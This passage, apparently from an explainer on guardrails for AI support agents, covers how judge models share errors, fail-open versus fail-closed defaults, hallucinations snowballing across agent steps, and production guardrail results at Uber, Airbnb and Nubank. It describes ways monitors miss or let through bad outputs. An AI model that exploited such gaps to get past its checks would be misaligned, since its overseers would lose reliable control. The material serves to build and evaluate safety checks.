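Using a different kind of model as the second judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLM judges with decision models, which don't write text. The LLM judges repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, and combining the two kinds in sequence brought only small gains. When both judges consistently make the same error, there is no contradiction to detect (*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, 2026).

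Two checks can also fail together because they rely on the same text. If the search returns last year's fare rules, judge models from two developers will both accept the 48-hour promise. Adding a gate helps the airline more than adding a second judge, because a gate doesn't depend on the retrieved passage or on a model's interpretation of it.

### Failing open or closed

A check can also crash, time out or lose its connection. A system fails open if it then lets the output through, and fails closed if it blocks it. Vendors choose different defaults:

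- OpenAI's guardrail library fails open, in a mode it calls "fail-safe". Developers can turn on a strict mode that raises an error instead.
- LangWatch's gateway fails closed. If a check on a response is unavailable, the user gets an error message instead of the response.
- Fiddler's guardrail fails closed if the software can't reach the service, but open if a check inside the service times out or fails.

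A developer who leaves Fiddler's settings unchanged could believe that the system always fails closed, when a slow check would let the output pass.

The threshold formula also applies when a check is down. The airline then knows only the average risk, which is 5% in the earlier example. That is above the 4% threshold calculated from its prices, so it should fail closed. For questions about airport lounges, where a mistake costs little, it could fail open. Handing everything to employees during an outage works only if there are enough of them.

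### Errors across steps

If an agent takes ten steps, and each independently has a 98% chance of being grounded, about 82% of its runs (0.98¹⁰) will have no ungrounded steps. For 95% of runs to have none, each step would need about a 99.5% chance of being grounded.

The steps are often not independent, because a later step may use an earlier one's result. Suppose the airline's agent misreads the booking record and writes "booked this morning" in its notes. It later tells the customer that she can still cancel for a full refund. A support check that includes the notes in its context will mark this claim as supported.

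In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) had four agents produce financial reports and planted 346 wrong numbers in the first agent's work. The second agent calculated from the numbers, the third wrote the report, and the fourth reviewed it without seeing the sources. A GPT-4o judge, also without the sources, detected 72.0% of the errors after the first agent but only 50.9% after the last. A wrong cost figure is easier to recognize than a sentence about "cost headwinds" based on it.

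In a second test, a program compared the numbers with reference values. When it checked after every agent, 16.2% of the errors survived, compared with 58.4% when it checked only at the end and 60.7% with no check. Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than the method. But the comparison is unfair to the final check, which could detect errors but not correct them. A company could use a final check to block the report. In their first test, a similar program still detected 67.1% of the errors after the last agent.

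The results support checking early. The first check caught 75.4% of the errors, and the next two raised the total only to 76.9%. Correcting an error was harder than finding it. In about a third of the cases where a check caught an error, the next agent left out the wrong number but didn't use the right one.

Early errors are also common when they aren't planted as part of a test. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) found that in research agents from Google and OpenAI, over 57% of the errors that led to others occurred in the first third of the run. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) attributed nearly 70% of hallucinations in models' reasoning to the influence of earlier steps, because the model answered correctly when asked about the step alone.

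An agent's software should therefore label which text came from a document or database and which the agent wrote, and the support check should count only the first kind as evidence. The software should also remove blocked messages from the conversation history. OpenAI warns that a blocked message left there goes back to the model on every later turn. Airbnb removes them from its support agent's history so that they can't influence later replies, according to QCon San Francisco's *How Airbnb Guardrailed Its AI Customer Support Agent* (2026).

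### Evidence from live systems

Stoianov and colleagues tested their agent on customers' questions about a referral program. It closed 80.8% of conversations without an employee, up from 63.3% with the old scripted bot. Fewer customers came back within 48 hours (28.9%, down from 34.1%), which suggests that the agent wasn't just closing unresolved cases. Reviewers found critical errors in 0.7% of 722 conversation segments. The agent could only look things up, so these results don't show how safely it would handle refunds.

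*Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that carries out actions scoring above a threshold and hands the rest to an employee. A second model scores each important action, having been trained on employees' earlier decisions to accept or correct the system's suggestions. The system completed 45% of sessions alone and cut employees' active time per customer from 227 to 139 seconds, without a significant change in how correctly cases were resolved.

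They set the threshold so that employees would accept a target share of the approved actions, for example 90%. This is an average, so some approved actions can carry a risk of rejection well above 10%. Acceptance is also only a rough measure of correctness, because 37% of the rejections came from employees' preferences or optional steps. If results worsen for one type of request, the system goes back to only suggesting actions for that type.

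Handover rates are easy to misread. Gupta and colleagues note that Nubank could raise customers' satisfaction with the AI by sending difficult cases and frustrated customers straight to employees, but this would reduce automation. Their card-delivery agent improved both satisfaction and automation, raising self-service by 29 percentage points, but its satisfaction score was still 10 points below that of expert staff.

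Uber reports false blocks below 1% and false approvals below 2% in production. These figures are for judging whether a message falls within the agent's job, which is usually easier than judging whether documents support a claim. Uber's system also rejects 2.1% of prompts without checking them because they are too long, and any legitimate ones among them would be additional false blocks.

Pal and colleagues wanted 90% of Uber's checks to finish within 100 milliseconds, which ruled out models they could reach only through another company's servers. Their model answers with a single token, and the software reuses the computation for the instructions, which make up about 93% of the input. In load tests, 90% of calls finished within about 61 milliseconds, not counting network delays. PolicyGuard and ARc take several seconds because they do much more work per check, so they are better suited to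 checking refunds than every line of a chat.

Uber and Airbnb both run new guardrails in shadow mode first, recording verdicts on real traffic without blocking anything. At Airbnb, this exposed a configuration that would have blocked too many legitimate messages. Pal and colleagues warn that a block rate doesn't measure errors. They have people review cases where the guardrail's verdict differs from a stronger judge's, along with a sample where the verdicts match, since both may be wrong.
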